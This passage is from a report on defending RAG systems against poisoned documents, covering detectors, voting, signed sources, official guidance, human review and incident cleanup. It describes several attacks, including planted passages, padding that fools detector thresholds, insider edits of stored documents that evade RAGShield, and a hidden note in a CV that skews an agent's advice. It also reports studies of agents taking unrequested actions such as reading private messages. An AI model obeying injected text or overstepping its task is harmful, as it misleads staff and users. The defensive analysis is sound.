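Cheng and colleagues' filter, a different system also called RAGuard, combines similarity to the question with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758 when the question was removed. The method in the last row only checks whether a passage repeats the question, so it isn't a serious defence. It still caught every planted passage in the original texts and blocked few genuine ones, so a good score on those texts doesn't show that a detector can recognise anything beyond a repeated question.

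TrustRAG and RAGDefender held up better because they look for groups of similar passages, and PoisonedRAG plants five similar texts per question. An attacker who plants only one wouldn't create such a group. A high removal rate is also less useful when the search returns few genuine passages. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the five passages a search returned, it removed 99% of the planted ones. But all five were often planted, so the model received no documents for 84 of 100 questions.

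The clearest threshold failure came from the medical documents, where the planted texts were shorter than the genuine ones. The researchers padded them to normal length with shuffled words. Their own detector still ranked the documents well, with an AUROC of 0.953, but the share of planted texts it missed at its fixed threshold rose from zero to 98.6%. It had learned to treat short documents as suspicious, so the padding made the planted ones look safe. A threshold chosen to block 5% of genuine documents would have cut the misses to 32.1%. When the researchers removed both the question and the difference in length, the ranking was no better than guessing, so no threshold could have helped.

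The study is small, with 40 questions and one retriever in each test. The researchers rebuilt seven of the detectors themselves and generated most of the planted texts from templates. Their two warning signs, repeated questions and unusual length, helped predict which document collections would be too easy, but gave the wrong prediction in 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and detector. These results are reason enough to doubt near-perfect scores on the old benchmarks, but they do not show which filter a clinic or utility should buy.

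### A false alarm for every hundred documents

Benchmarks also contain a far higher share of planted documents than a real archive probably would. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, between 9% and 75% of the retrieved passages were planted. The table shows the results of a hypothetical detector on a million retrieved passages, first with 9% planted and then with one in 10,000, a rate that is also hypothetical. The detector catches 90% of planted passages and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones.

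| | 9% planted | 1 in 10,000 planted |
|---|---|---|
| Planted passages | 90,000 | 100 |
| Planted passages flagged | 81,000 | 90 |
| Genuine passages flagged | 9,100 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 0.9% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. In general, if h is the share of planted passages it catches, f is the share of genuine ones it wrongly flags and π is the share that are planted:

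Pr(planted | flagged) = hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π))

When π is much smaller than f, almost every alarm is false. In the second column, a reviewer would have to check about 112 alarms for each planted passage found. At least half the alarms would be correct only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one genuine passage in 11,000.

Small tests can't establish a rate that low. Each run in Kumar and Sahaym's tests scored 400 passages. Even if a detector flagged none of 400 genuine passages, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75%, or one in 133.

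Automatically blocking flagged passages removes the need to review them, but it affects many ordinary answers. If a system retrieves ten genuine passages per question and the detector has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the system will block at least one passage for 9.6% of questions. This does little harm if the other nine contain the same information, but if the blocked passage was the only one containing the answer, the model is left with no evidence for it.

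An operator of a private archive can reduce the burden by keeping a list of approved documents. The same genuine documents come up repeatedly, so a reviewer who has cleared one can leave it on the list until somebody changes the document. The open web has too many pages for this. A detector is also more useful when the operator already has reason to suspect planted documents, such as after an intruder has entered the archive, because π is then higher.

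### Accuracy, delay and lost minority sources

When there is no attack, RobustRAG's effect on performance depends on the task. With Mistral 7B, an ordinary system answered 69% of the questions in one short-answer set correctly. RobustRAG scored 71% when it combined the answers by keyword and 62% when it combined them token by token. For writing biographies, its quality score was 63 to 71 out of 100, compared with 78 for the ordinary system.

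Voting is harder when a question requires facts from several documents, because each document may support only part of the answer. Xiang and colleagues left such questions to later work. The TRIS filters also had trouble with HotpotQA, which contains many such questions. The system answered 58% correctly with the filters on during an attack, compared with 74% with no attack and no filters.

RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. Leaving out one passage at a time takes six model calls for five passages and eleven for ten, although an operator can run many of them in parallel. The TRIS filters other than the consistency filter add about 12 milliseconds. An engineer checking a pump's shutdown limit can wait 19 seconds for the consistency filter, but most people using a search engine wouldn't. An operator could therefore save the slow checks for questions where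 a wrong answer would be dangerous.

It is harder to notice when a system loses a minority source. Suppose a medicines regulator lowers the recommended dose of a common drug from 20 milligrams to 10. The clinic's archive holds one new guideline and nine old leaflets. Voting returns 20, and the guarantee makes that wrong answer hard to change because it protects whichever answer has the most votes, whether or not it is true. A clustering filter may discard the new guideline because it differs from the rest. If the guideline does lead the model to answer 10, the filter that leaves out one passage at a time may discard the guideline because removing it changes the answer.

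The first accurate report of anything new is in the same position. In a system that counted pages, copies of the accusation against Talarico could have outvoted Lead Stories' fact-check. All of these methods can fail to distinguish a lone new guideline from a lone forgery, so the clinic would have to check who issued the document.

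## Can sources be authenticated and gaps in reliable information filled?

A filter may be unable to tell a new guideline from a forgery. But if the medicines regulator signs its documents digitally, the clinic's software can check that a file came from the regulator before storing it. An archive that depends on a few known publishers could require such signatures. Most pages on the open web are unsigned, so good answers there depend more on how a system chooses its sources and on whether reliable pages exist.

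### Signing a document

A publisher that signs documents has two linked keys, a private one it keeps secret and a public one it gives to everyone. Before the publisher releases a guideline, its software computes a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if even one digit does. The software then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. When a clinic receives the file, its software recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if someone has changed a dose from 10 to 20, or if a forger signed with a different key.

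The signature check doesn't depend on the document's wording, so more convincing writing doesn't help a forger pass it. If the water utility had rejected bulletins without a valid signature, it would have blocked the altered pump bulletin, because the attacker would have needed the supplier's private key to sign it.

The system also has to store the result. Because it splits each file into chunks, it must copy the record of origin to every chunk and pass that record on with the text, so that the nurse or technician can see it in the answer.

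### RAGShield

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a design of this kind for government RAG systems. It treats a poisoned archive like a compromised software update, which carries malicious code to users from a supplier they trust.

When a new document arrives, RAGShield strips out invisible text, computes the hash and checks the signature. It blocks documents that lack a valid signature or had more than 20% of their content hidden. It records each accepted document's hash, source, signing key, time and trust level.

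| Trust level | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | US Code, Federal Register | 1.0 |
| Official | Publications of the tax and social security agencies | 0.8 |
| Institutional | Government audit reports, memos between agencies | 0.6 |
| Public | Public comments, documents released on request | 0.3 |
| Unknown | Unsigned or older material | 0.1 |

The weight affects the ranking:

score = similarity × trust^α

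The operator chooses α. Trust has no effect when α is 0, and Patil used 1 in the tests. Suppose the forged leaflet on the rare drug was already in the clinic's archive, unsigned, when the clinic adopted this system. Its similarity of 0.84 had ranked it first, but its new score is 0.84 × 0.1, or 0.084. If the genuine leaflets count as official, the best of them scores 0.79 × 0.8, or 0.632, and even the fifth scores 0.416, so the model never receives the forgery. The same calculation would also rank a correct leaflet low if nobody had signed it.

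For legal and medical questions, RAGShield also requires a trust level of at least 0.8. It gives the model the trust level of every passage, and the answer's citations include the source, the trust level and the result of the signature check. If the evidence is insufficient, the system can flag the answer or refuse to give one.

A signature can't stop an employee with a valid key, so RAGShield also compares each new document with the existing archive. It looks for documents that resemble an authoritative one without matching it, have no support from other documents, or differ unusually from others on the same subject.

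Patil tested the design on 500 Wikipedia passages and 200 questions from Natural Questions, with 63 planted documents. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Attacker | No defence | Signatures and hidden-text check only | Comparison with archive only | RAGShield | RobustRAG | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.5% |
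| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Hidden text in a valid document | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.5% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.0% |

As expected, signatures did not stop attacks by insiders. More surprisingly, they did not improve the overall result, because comparing documents with the archive stopped every attack without them. RobustRAG, the voting system, did almost as well as the archive comparison. The attacks were also weak, since at most 13% succeeded with no defence. These scores therefore don't make the case for signatures, which rests instead on the cryptography working however well a forger writes.

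The test was partly a simulation. Patil imitated the signatures with a simpler code based on a shared secret, and wrote simplified versions of RobustRAG and RAGDefender. None of the ten examples about taxes and benefits involved a deployed model. In one of them, an insider raises a standard deduction from $15,000 to $15,500.

One attack did succeed, on 17.5% of the questions. An insider changed a single number in each of 20 documents already in the archive, such as 1788 to 1789. RAGShield didn't check the edited documents because it compares only new ones with the archive. Rechecking the stored hashes would reveal such changes, unless the insider could also replace the hashes or sign the new version.

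An archive is less reliable for checking new documents the more forgeries it already contains. No attacks succeeded when 2% of the archive was poisoned in advance, but 5.7% succeeded when 5% was poisoned and 12.9% when 10% was. Genuine changes are also a problem for this method, as they are for filters and voting. Patil expects a real policy change to appear in several places, such as a regulation, a notice and new guidance. That is reasonable for tax law, but the first of those documents will arrive before the others can confirm it.

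Patil also argues that if a share p of the archive has valid signatures, attackers without a key can succeed at most (1 − p) times as often as before. This holds only if attacks fall evenly on signed and unsigned documents. An attacker who can tamper with unsigned documents would pick a question that only those documents answer, and signing the rest wouldn't help.

The added computing time is small, at an estimated 6 milliseconds per document and 10 milliseconds per question. Getting publishers to sign their documents is harder. The US Government Publishing Office already signs Federal Register documents, but most government documents have no such system. Patil therefore suggests intermediate steps, which exist only as a design. They would cap the trust level at 0.5 for a document only fetched over a secure connection from an official address, 0.6 for one with a hash recorded on entry, and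 0.8 for one that agrees with several official sources. Under the rule for medical questions, a clinic could use only documents in the last group until its publishers began signing.

### What the 2025 guidance asks for

In May 2025, the NSA and five other security agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued *AI Data Security* for organisations that use AI, including operators of critical infrastructure. They recommend using authoritative sources where possible, recording where data came from in a signed ledger whose existing entries can't be changed, and using hashes to detect changes to data in storage or transit. They also recommend that publishers sign the original data and that anyone who revises it sign the revision, using methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Their other recommendations include access controls, encryption and certified storage devices.

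The guidance covers data used to "train and operate" AI systems, but most of its detail concerns training. The advice on signatures lists only data that changes a model's parameters, and RAG does not appear in the document. NSA and its partners tell developers to verify the database's certificate before a training run and to abort if the check fails. A utility would have to work out the equivalent itself, such as verifying the archive before the assistant searches it. Most of the advice applies easily to an archive, which needs hashes, ledgers and access controls as much as a training set does.

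The agencies suggest that sudden, large changes in a system's performance point to an attack, and slow ones to ordinary drift in the data. This guidance works poorly for forged sources, because one forged bulletin would affect a handful of answers and leave average performance unchanged.

For data collected from the open web, NSA and its partners call decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" and prefer consensus among websites. For example, a developer might trust an image's caption only if it appears with the image on many websites. This rule, like voting, would count each Pravda site as a separate source. Counting independent publishers instead would help if the system could tell who owns each site.

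### Authentic but false

A valid signature shows who published a text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is true. The agencies say that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, can't show that a file's content is true either.

An employee of the pump supplier who is authorized to sign bulletins could sign one that gives the wrong temperature. An intruder who takes over an official account could do the same if the publisher's software automatically signs whatever the account publishes. Publishers can make this harder by keeping the signing key on a separate system and having a second person approve each signature. A signed falsehood may do more damage than an unsigned one because a system like RAGShield ranks it higher.

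Old documents cause a similar problem without any attacker. The signature on a withdrawn guideline remains mathematically valid, so the clinic also needs expiry dates or a list of withdrawn guidelines. Otherwise a signed guideline with last year's dose could outrank the corrected version.

An official publisher may also mislead people deliberately. Tech Policy Press' *language models trained on state media sources launder propaganda* warns that language models could make state media more persuasive by disguising where a claim comes from. A record of origin shown to the reader would reveal the source of text the system retrieved, but not of what the model absorbed from state media in training.

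### Approved sources and ratings

Without signatures, a system can restrict itself to vetted sources. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of this. They tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the EU, ahead of a referendum planned for August 2026 on resuming Iceland's membership talks. The service answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in EU affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

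| | Approved articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that found the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Answers with at least one source flagged | 6% | 35% |
| Reviews that found the answer publishable with minor edits, if it answered the question | 87% | 72% |

The approved articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so they often had nothing on the current debate. When they covered a question, the answers were at least as good as those from the web. The figures in the second row aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag an approved article only as outdated and a web page only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Most flags were also one person's judgement. Even so, 87 of the 110 flags on web pages were for untrustworthiness, and the answers that relied on flagged pages read about as well as the others, so a user couldn't have spotted them by their style.

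The service's instructions for web searches included a list of trusted domains. When Einarsson and colleagues removed the list in a separate test, the share of citations to listed domains fell only from 21% to 12%. The model may not follow a list in its instructions. Search software could enforce the list by returning only pages from those domains, but the service would then have the same gaps as any other restricted collection.

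Small technical changes affected citations more than the list did. The live version of the service never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in 287 web answers. The separate test used the same model and questions but a different format for recording citations, and RÚV received 50 citations with the list and 50 without it. An operator therefore has to test the finished product, because results from a slightly different configuration may not apply to it.

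Ratings are more flexible than a list because a system can give a weak source less weight without excluding it. Auditors also use ratings to compare products. According to *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), most sources that chat assistants cited were highly credible. GPT-4o and GPT-5 drew on a wider range of domains than Perplexity, which broadened their coverage but exposed them to more unreliable material. On the war in Ukraine, the assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them linked to Russian propaganda outlets.

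A single rating for a whole website can be too coarse. Reviewers in Iceland flagged the mainstream news site Vísir eight times, but every flag for untrustworthiness concerned an opinion piece from a member of the public, not the site's own reporting. Propagandists can also move to another platform. The Decoder reported that after Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it cited the network's posts on the Russian social network VK instead. New websites have no rating, and excluding them shuts out honest newcomers, while trusting them by default lets in any site a propagandist has just set up.

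### Warnings when evidence is thin

A system can also admit that it has too little information to answer. The Icelandic service did this when it answered from the approved articles. In 87% of the reviews that found a question unanswered, the answer had stated that the articles held too little information. The researchers scored these answers as failures, but it is much better for a public service to admit this than to guess confidently.

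Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines show a warning on queries that fall into a data void and pass it on to the chatbots that use their results. Some search engines already show such warnings, but inconsistently, and little is known about whether chatbots do anything similar. A warning doesn't require anyone to rule on the claim. However, to recognise a void, the system would have to count independent sources of reasonable quality, so it would still need source ratings.

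The position of a warning also matters. Morgan Wack, the University of Zurich researcher, told NPR that caveats are better than nothing, but he doubted they help a reader who must first scroll past several repetitions of the falsehood. An AI summary has less room for caveats than a chatbot's answer, so the simplest remedy may be to show no summary. Bing no longer generates one for the failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft, but that fix came only after journalists found the errors.

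### Filling the void

Publishing reliable information gives an AI system something better to retrieve. The best measurement of its effect comes from *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, apparently the work that NPR credits to Wack and other researchers. The paper tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations and collected 2,268 answers. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers and repeated it in 3%. The other 16% would have left a reader unsure whether the fabrication was true.

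The models rejected a story 93% of the time if at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked it, compared with 76% for other stories. If each story had the same number of answers, these averages imply that only about 19 of the 63 had a fact-check, so the comparison covers a few dozen stories, not thousands of independent cases. Fact-checkers also tend to choose prominent stories, which probably receive more news coverage, and that coverage may explain part of the difference. However, the models echoed specific wording from the published corrections when those had appeared in time for their training, which suggests that the fact-checks themselves had some effect.

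Fact-checks that reach a chatbot through training can help against old falsehoods, but they have to wait for a new model. They couldn't have helped a Texan who asked about James Talarico the day after the video appeared. A chatbot that searches the web can use a fact-check as soon as a search engine lists it, even if it is in another language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots had found and summarised a debunking that existed only in Turkish.

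Fact-checkers can't rebut every false claim. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate of more than 400 organisations producing about 110,000 fact-checks a year. In 2024, the Pravda network alone published about 33 articles for every fact-check in that estimate. That ratio exaggerates the difficulty, since the articles repeat one another and fact-checkers can rebut thousands of copies with one good page. Debunking can also help spread a claim, as may have happened with the hot-dog contest. Fact-checks probably work best when the writer states in the first sentence that the claim is false, because a retriever may pass on only one chunk of the page.

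Publishers can fill some gaps before anyone exploits them. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines work with reputable news organisations to do this, and that journalism and academic research need more support. Filling gaps in advance is feasible for foreseeable questions, such as the dose of a rare drug, but not for subjects that someone has yet to make up, such as a fictitious laboratory in Armenia.

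Someone also has to be responsible for filling gaps in reliable information. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reports that no single UK institution has the job of keeping reliable information visible in a crisis. Several bodies share responsibility for elections, online safety and crisis communication, and their roles overlap or are unclear.

### Who decides which sources count?

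Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it, which is awkward for a public body. In their own data, the outlets that reviewers flagged most had right-leaning, nationalist audiences, and the researchers acknowledge that reviewers who specialise in EU affairs may have had pro-EU leanings. In a national survey, the public also rated those outlets among the least politically independent, which supports the reviewers. But a list based on the reviewers' flags could have removed much of one side of a referendum debate from a state-funded service.

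Lists can also entrench large publishers, because raters may never notice small ones. A place on a list could be worth money, too. In *Revealed*, a release from the British think tank IPPR, the head of the News Media Association calls for AI companies to pay publishers for the journalism they use.

One reply is that AI companies already favour some sources over others. IPPR found that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC. A published list with stated criteria and a right of appeal would at least let outsiders challenge the choice of sources. The release goes further and says that government needs to shape which news people get from AI, which is what critics of such lists fear.

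Einarsson and colleagues prefer lighter measures. A service could show readers where each claim comes from, and independent experts could label sources without any power to remove them. Readers could also choose which kinds of source to include before they ask, which respects their freedom but may give some of them worse information. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), researchers gave six AI agents a stored memory that the user distrusted mainstream media. The share of answers citing misinformation or conspiracy articles rose by 6.3 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 5.5 it rose from 24% to 54%, while three OpenAI models never cited such articles. Citing an article exposes readers to it even when the answer doesn't endorse it.

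How much the objection matters depends on the question. A water utility that accepts pump bulletins only from the manufacturer isn't silencing anyone. But no official body can give a definitive answer on whether Iceland should join the EU. For questions like that, giving readers labels that identify each source is safer than using a list that limits which sources they see.

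## What limits the damage when a false document gets through?

Signatures, ratings and approved lists still let some false documents through. Other controls are designed for these cases. They limit what a false answer can trigger and help an organisation undo the consequences.

Two sets of official guidance describe most of these controls. CISA and ASD's ACSC issued the first, for OT operators, in December 2025. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published the second, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which covers AI agents. Neither focuses on forged documents, but most of the controls work regardless of why the AI's answer is wrong.

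### Keeping a false answer away from the equipment

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise against letting language models make safety decisions in OT because the models are unreliable, and an operator may act on a figure that a model has made up. The advice applies equally to a figure the model has copied from a forgery. It is less clear whether it covers the technician at the water utility, who asks an assistant for a pump's shutdown limit and then changes the setting. The technician formally makes the decision, but if nobody checks the number elsewhere, the model has in effect made it. A careful utility would have staff read safety limits directly from a manual, not through the assistant.

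The agencies want people involved in decisions about critical operations, but the form of that involvement depends on what the AI system can do. If it only makes recommendations, operators can put them through their existing change management process. A new shutdown limit then needs the same approvals whether an engineer or an AI system proposed it. The agencies are warier of AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice. For these systems, they call for safety thresholds or readings from other sensors that give a person a chance to step in.

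Network design can keep a misled model from reaching the pump. The agencies prefer designs in which the OT network sends data to the AI system without giving it a lasting connection back. An agent on the business network that follows an injected instruction then has no route to the pump's controller. The technician can still copy a false number from the AI system into the OT network by hand, so this design protects much better against injected instructions than against false facts.

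The agencies also ask for failsafes that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, and for thresholds that trigger the switch when an AI system performs badly. Such a threshold would probably miss one false answer among thousands of good ones. The agencies also recommend safe operating bounds on the equipment, which are more useful here. If the controller accepts no limit above 100 °C, it rejects the forged 120 °C however convincing the bulletin was. An attacker who knew the bound could forge a limit of 99 °C, but the bearing could then run only 9 degrees too hot rather than 30.

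Manual control only works as a fallback if staff still know how to do it. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails. They advise operators to maintain those skills and to train people in what to do when AI output is wrong. A technician who knows how hot a healthy bearing runs can also check the AI's output without relying on documents that may be forged.

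### Giving an agent less to misuse

ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as it needs them. The agencies suggest credentials that expire when the task is done, and say agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

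In one of their invented examples, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and, to avoid friction, gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. If the agent had only been able to draft orders, the attacker could have done no more than produce bad drafts.

The agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, before an agent carries them out. The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need approval, not the agent. This matters because a prompt injection that persuades an agent to delete a file might also persuade it that the deletion is routine.

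The agencies recommend confirming critical parts of an agent's output with multiple sources, and suggest having redundant agents check one another. But agents that all search the same archive count as only one check.

The table applies the main controls to the water utility. The costs are mostly inferences, since the agencies give no figures for them.

| Control | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
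| No safety decisions by language models | The false limit remains a suggestion | Staff look up safety limits themselves |
| Data flows only out of the OT network | A misled agent can't reach the controller | Staff enter every change by hand |
| Approval of changes | A second engineer can reject the new limit | Correct changes also wait |
| Safe operating bounds | The controller rejects extreme settings | Somebody has to set and update the bounds |
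| Independent sensors | The pump stops despite the wrong limit | Equipment, upkeep and some needless stops |
| Manual fallback | Water keeps flowing while staff investigate | Regular training and practice |
| Least privilege | An agent can't carry out most injected instructions | More setup, and some legitimate tasks fail |
| Low-risk tasks only | A false answer can't cause serious harm | The utility gives up the most valuable uses |

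Until security practices mature, the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. But having a person approve changes protects the pump only if that person can recognise a bad change.

### How often people catch a wrong answer

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Only 14 said they always verified a chatbot's answers, 39 said they never did, and the rest said they sometimes did. The responses were self-reported in May 2025, and people may have overstated how often they check.

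In *Thinking Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School report three experiments with 1,372 people. They gave participants reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and let some of them consult a chatbot. A hidden instruction made the chatbot give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that people in an experiment with 359 participants followed the chatbot's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026).

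Relying on a chatbot can still be sensible. If it is right with probability p, and the effects in the first experiment hold, the average change in accuracy in percentage points is

25p − 15(1 − p) = 40p − 15

This is positive whenever p is above 0.375. An assistant that is right 99% of the time would raise accuracy by almost 25 percentage points, so its users have good reason to trust it. An attacker needs it to be wrong on only one chosen question, and the staff have no warning to take more care with that question than with the others.

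In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an attacker has already compromised an agent. They had 303 people each carry out three of nine realistic tasks with such agents. In one task, a hidden note in a CV skewed the agent's hiring advice. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, counting "unsure" as a yes. Among people who had seen only a notice at the start, 8.6% had noticed something, and 2.7% could correctly describe the attack. The share who noticed something rose to 20.0% with a reminder beside every response and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work.

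Knowledge and concern did not help much. Participants with advanced IT skills noticed slightly less than the others with all three kinds of warning, although some of these groups were very small. In the medical task, which participants rated the most dangerous, only 7.3% noticed anything.

The percentages warrant some caution because the paper gives conflicting group sizes, roughly 100 people per warning in the description of the method but 183, 60 and 60 in the results. The alert also appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, so a real system would have to detect suspicious output before it could show the alert. If a forged bulletin passes the filters, no alert appears, and the staff are in much the same position as the group in which 8.6% noticed something.

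### Approving actions one by one

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested human approval of an AI assistant's actions by having 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

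| Who decides | Prompts per person | Time spent | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| A model passes doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

People who saw every action still approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Some of these were fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed. Without that call, the figure is 32%. In the second group, the model correctly passed all seven actions to people, who approved 46% of them. The rules did worst because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then usually said yes.

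These rates may not apply to a real attack. Nothing was at stake in the simulation, the assistant was overeager rather than compromised, and Yan assigned the later recruits only to the group that set rules.

Approving each action took about eight seconds. At that pace, approving 1,000 actions a day would take more than two hours, and many people would look for a way to skip it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a need to keep working, so a tool shouldn't treat them as a sign of growing trust.

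### Making review more useful

Feedback and rewards help people reject wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. This raised the rejection rate from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, so most wrong advice still got through. Engineers rarely get such feedback, since a pump with a false limit may run normally for months. An employer could supply it by planting harmless test errors and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Li and colleagues recommend such training with simulated attacks. With the two stronger warnings, over 90% of the participants who noticed an attack said they would be more careful in future, but the study didn't test whether they were.

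Reviewers also do better when checking is quick. In Li and colleagues' web search task, the interrupting alert raised the share of people who noticed something from 9.8% to 50%. In the trip-planning task, where checking meant working through an itinerary, it raised the share only from 7.9% to 15%. Warren and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often ignore links to sources but engage more with evidence shown next to the answer. In their own experiment with 5,151 people, however, labels showing an answer's sources or the chatbot's confidence had only small effects on how people judged the answer.

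The reviewer needs the right evidence as well. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. For example, a request to raise a pump's shutdown limit to 120 °C looks like routine maintenance. An approval screen could show the old limit and the passage the new one came from, with the document's issuer and date. Better still, it could ask the engineer to enter the limit from the supplier's printed manual before it shows the assistant's figure. None of these experiments tested that design, but it would give the engineer a source that the attacker hasn't altered.

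For some actions, a fixed ban is better than a review. The few "never" rules that Yan's participants set blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. An operator could ban whatever an agent never needs to do, let it carry out trivial and reversible actions freely, and require human approval only for the few others that matter. Reviewers would then see few enough requests to study each one.

### Cleaning up a poisoned archive

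Suppose that a technician phones the supplier and learns that the bulletin with the 120 °C limit is a forgery. The utility now has to find out who has already relied on it. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) contains response plans for several kinds of attack, including injected instructions and poisoned memories. Its plan for RAG poisoning deals with malicious tags attached to documents, so the utility would have to adapt it to a document whose contents are false. The response might go like this:

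1. Save the evidence before deleting anything, including the bulletin, the record of how it arrived and the assistant's logs.
2. Remove the bulletin from the archive, along with its chunks and vectors, and block it from returning. If the attacker replaced the file on the supplier's website, the next routine download would bring the forgery back.
3. Search the logs for every question for which the assistant retrieved the bulletin, and find the answers it gave.
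4. Trace what people did with those answers, and correct any settings they changed.
5. Delete notes in the assistant's memory that came from the bulletin, and look for copies of the false limit in other documents.
6. Tell everyone who received an affected answer, as well as the supplier, which can warn its other customers.
7. Ask the assistant the same questions again before putting it back into service.

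Deleting the bulletin doesn't remove copies of the false limit, which are easy to overlook. The utility's assistant also searches past work orders, so if a technician wrote "shutdown limit 120 °C, as advised" in one, the assistant could retrieve it later, and the number would then appear to come from the utility's own staff.

The third step depends on what the utility logged. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises investigators to use logs to establish which users were involved, what content the system retrieved and which actions followed. In a hypothetical case, the assistant answers 400 questions a day and the bulletin was in the archive for 60 days, for a total of 24,000 answers. If the logs show that the assistant retrieved the bulletin for 30 questions and answered "120 °C" to nine of them, staff can start with those nine and then read the other 21. Without a record of what the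 assistant retrieved, they would have to search all 24,000 answers, if those were saved, or recheck every pump of that model.

Logs are useful only if they go back far enough, and a utility that deletes them after 30 days may have nothing to search. The logs should also record the exact passages the assistant read, because the document may have changed since. ASD's ACSC and its partners acknowledge that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, which makes the useful parts hard to find. They also advise preventing agents from writing to the logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them, which makes it harder for a compromised agent to hide what it did.

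Notifying people who received a false answer is easier for a utility, which knows its staff, than for the operator of a public chatbot. Someone who asked a chatbot about a candidate may not have been signed in, and may have repeated the answer to friends. Any legal duty to report the incident is additional and may have a different deadline.

### Do operators follow the advice?

The December guidance is voluntary, and neither document reports how many operators follow its recommendations. BP, several security companies and Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to the guidance, which suggests industry interest but doesn't show that any of them follow it.

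PG&E, which runs Diablo Canyon, and California's grid operator both say that people make the final decisions when using their tools, which matches part of the December guidance. But Diablo Canyon's staff were using their search tool, Neutron, before the guidance appeared, so PG&E's choice can't be a response to it. Both operators also describe who is supposed to decide, but don't report how often reviewers overrule the tools.

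ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to restrict AI agents to low-risk tasks, but they also write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". If that description is accurate, some organisations had already given agents riskier tasks than the agencies now recommend.
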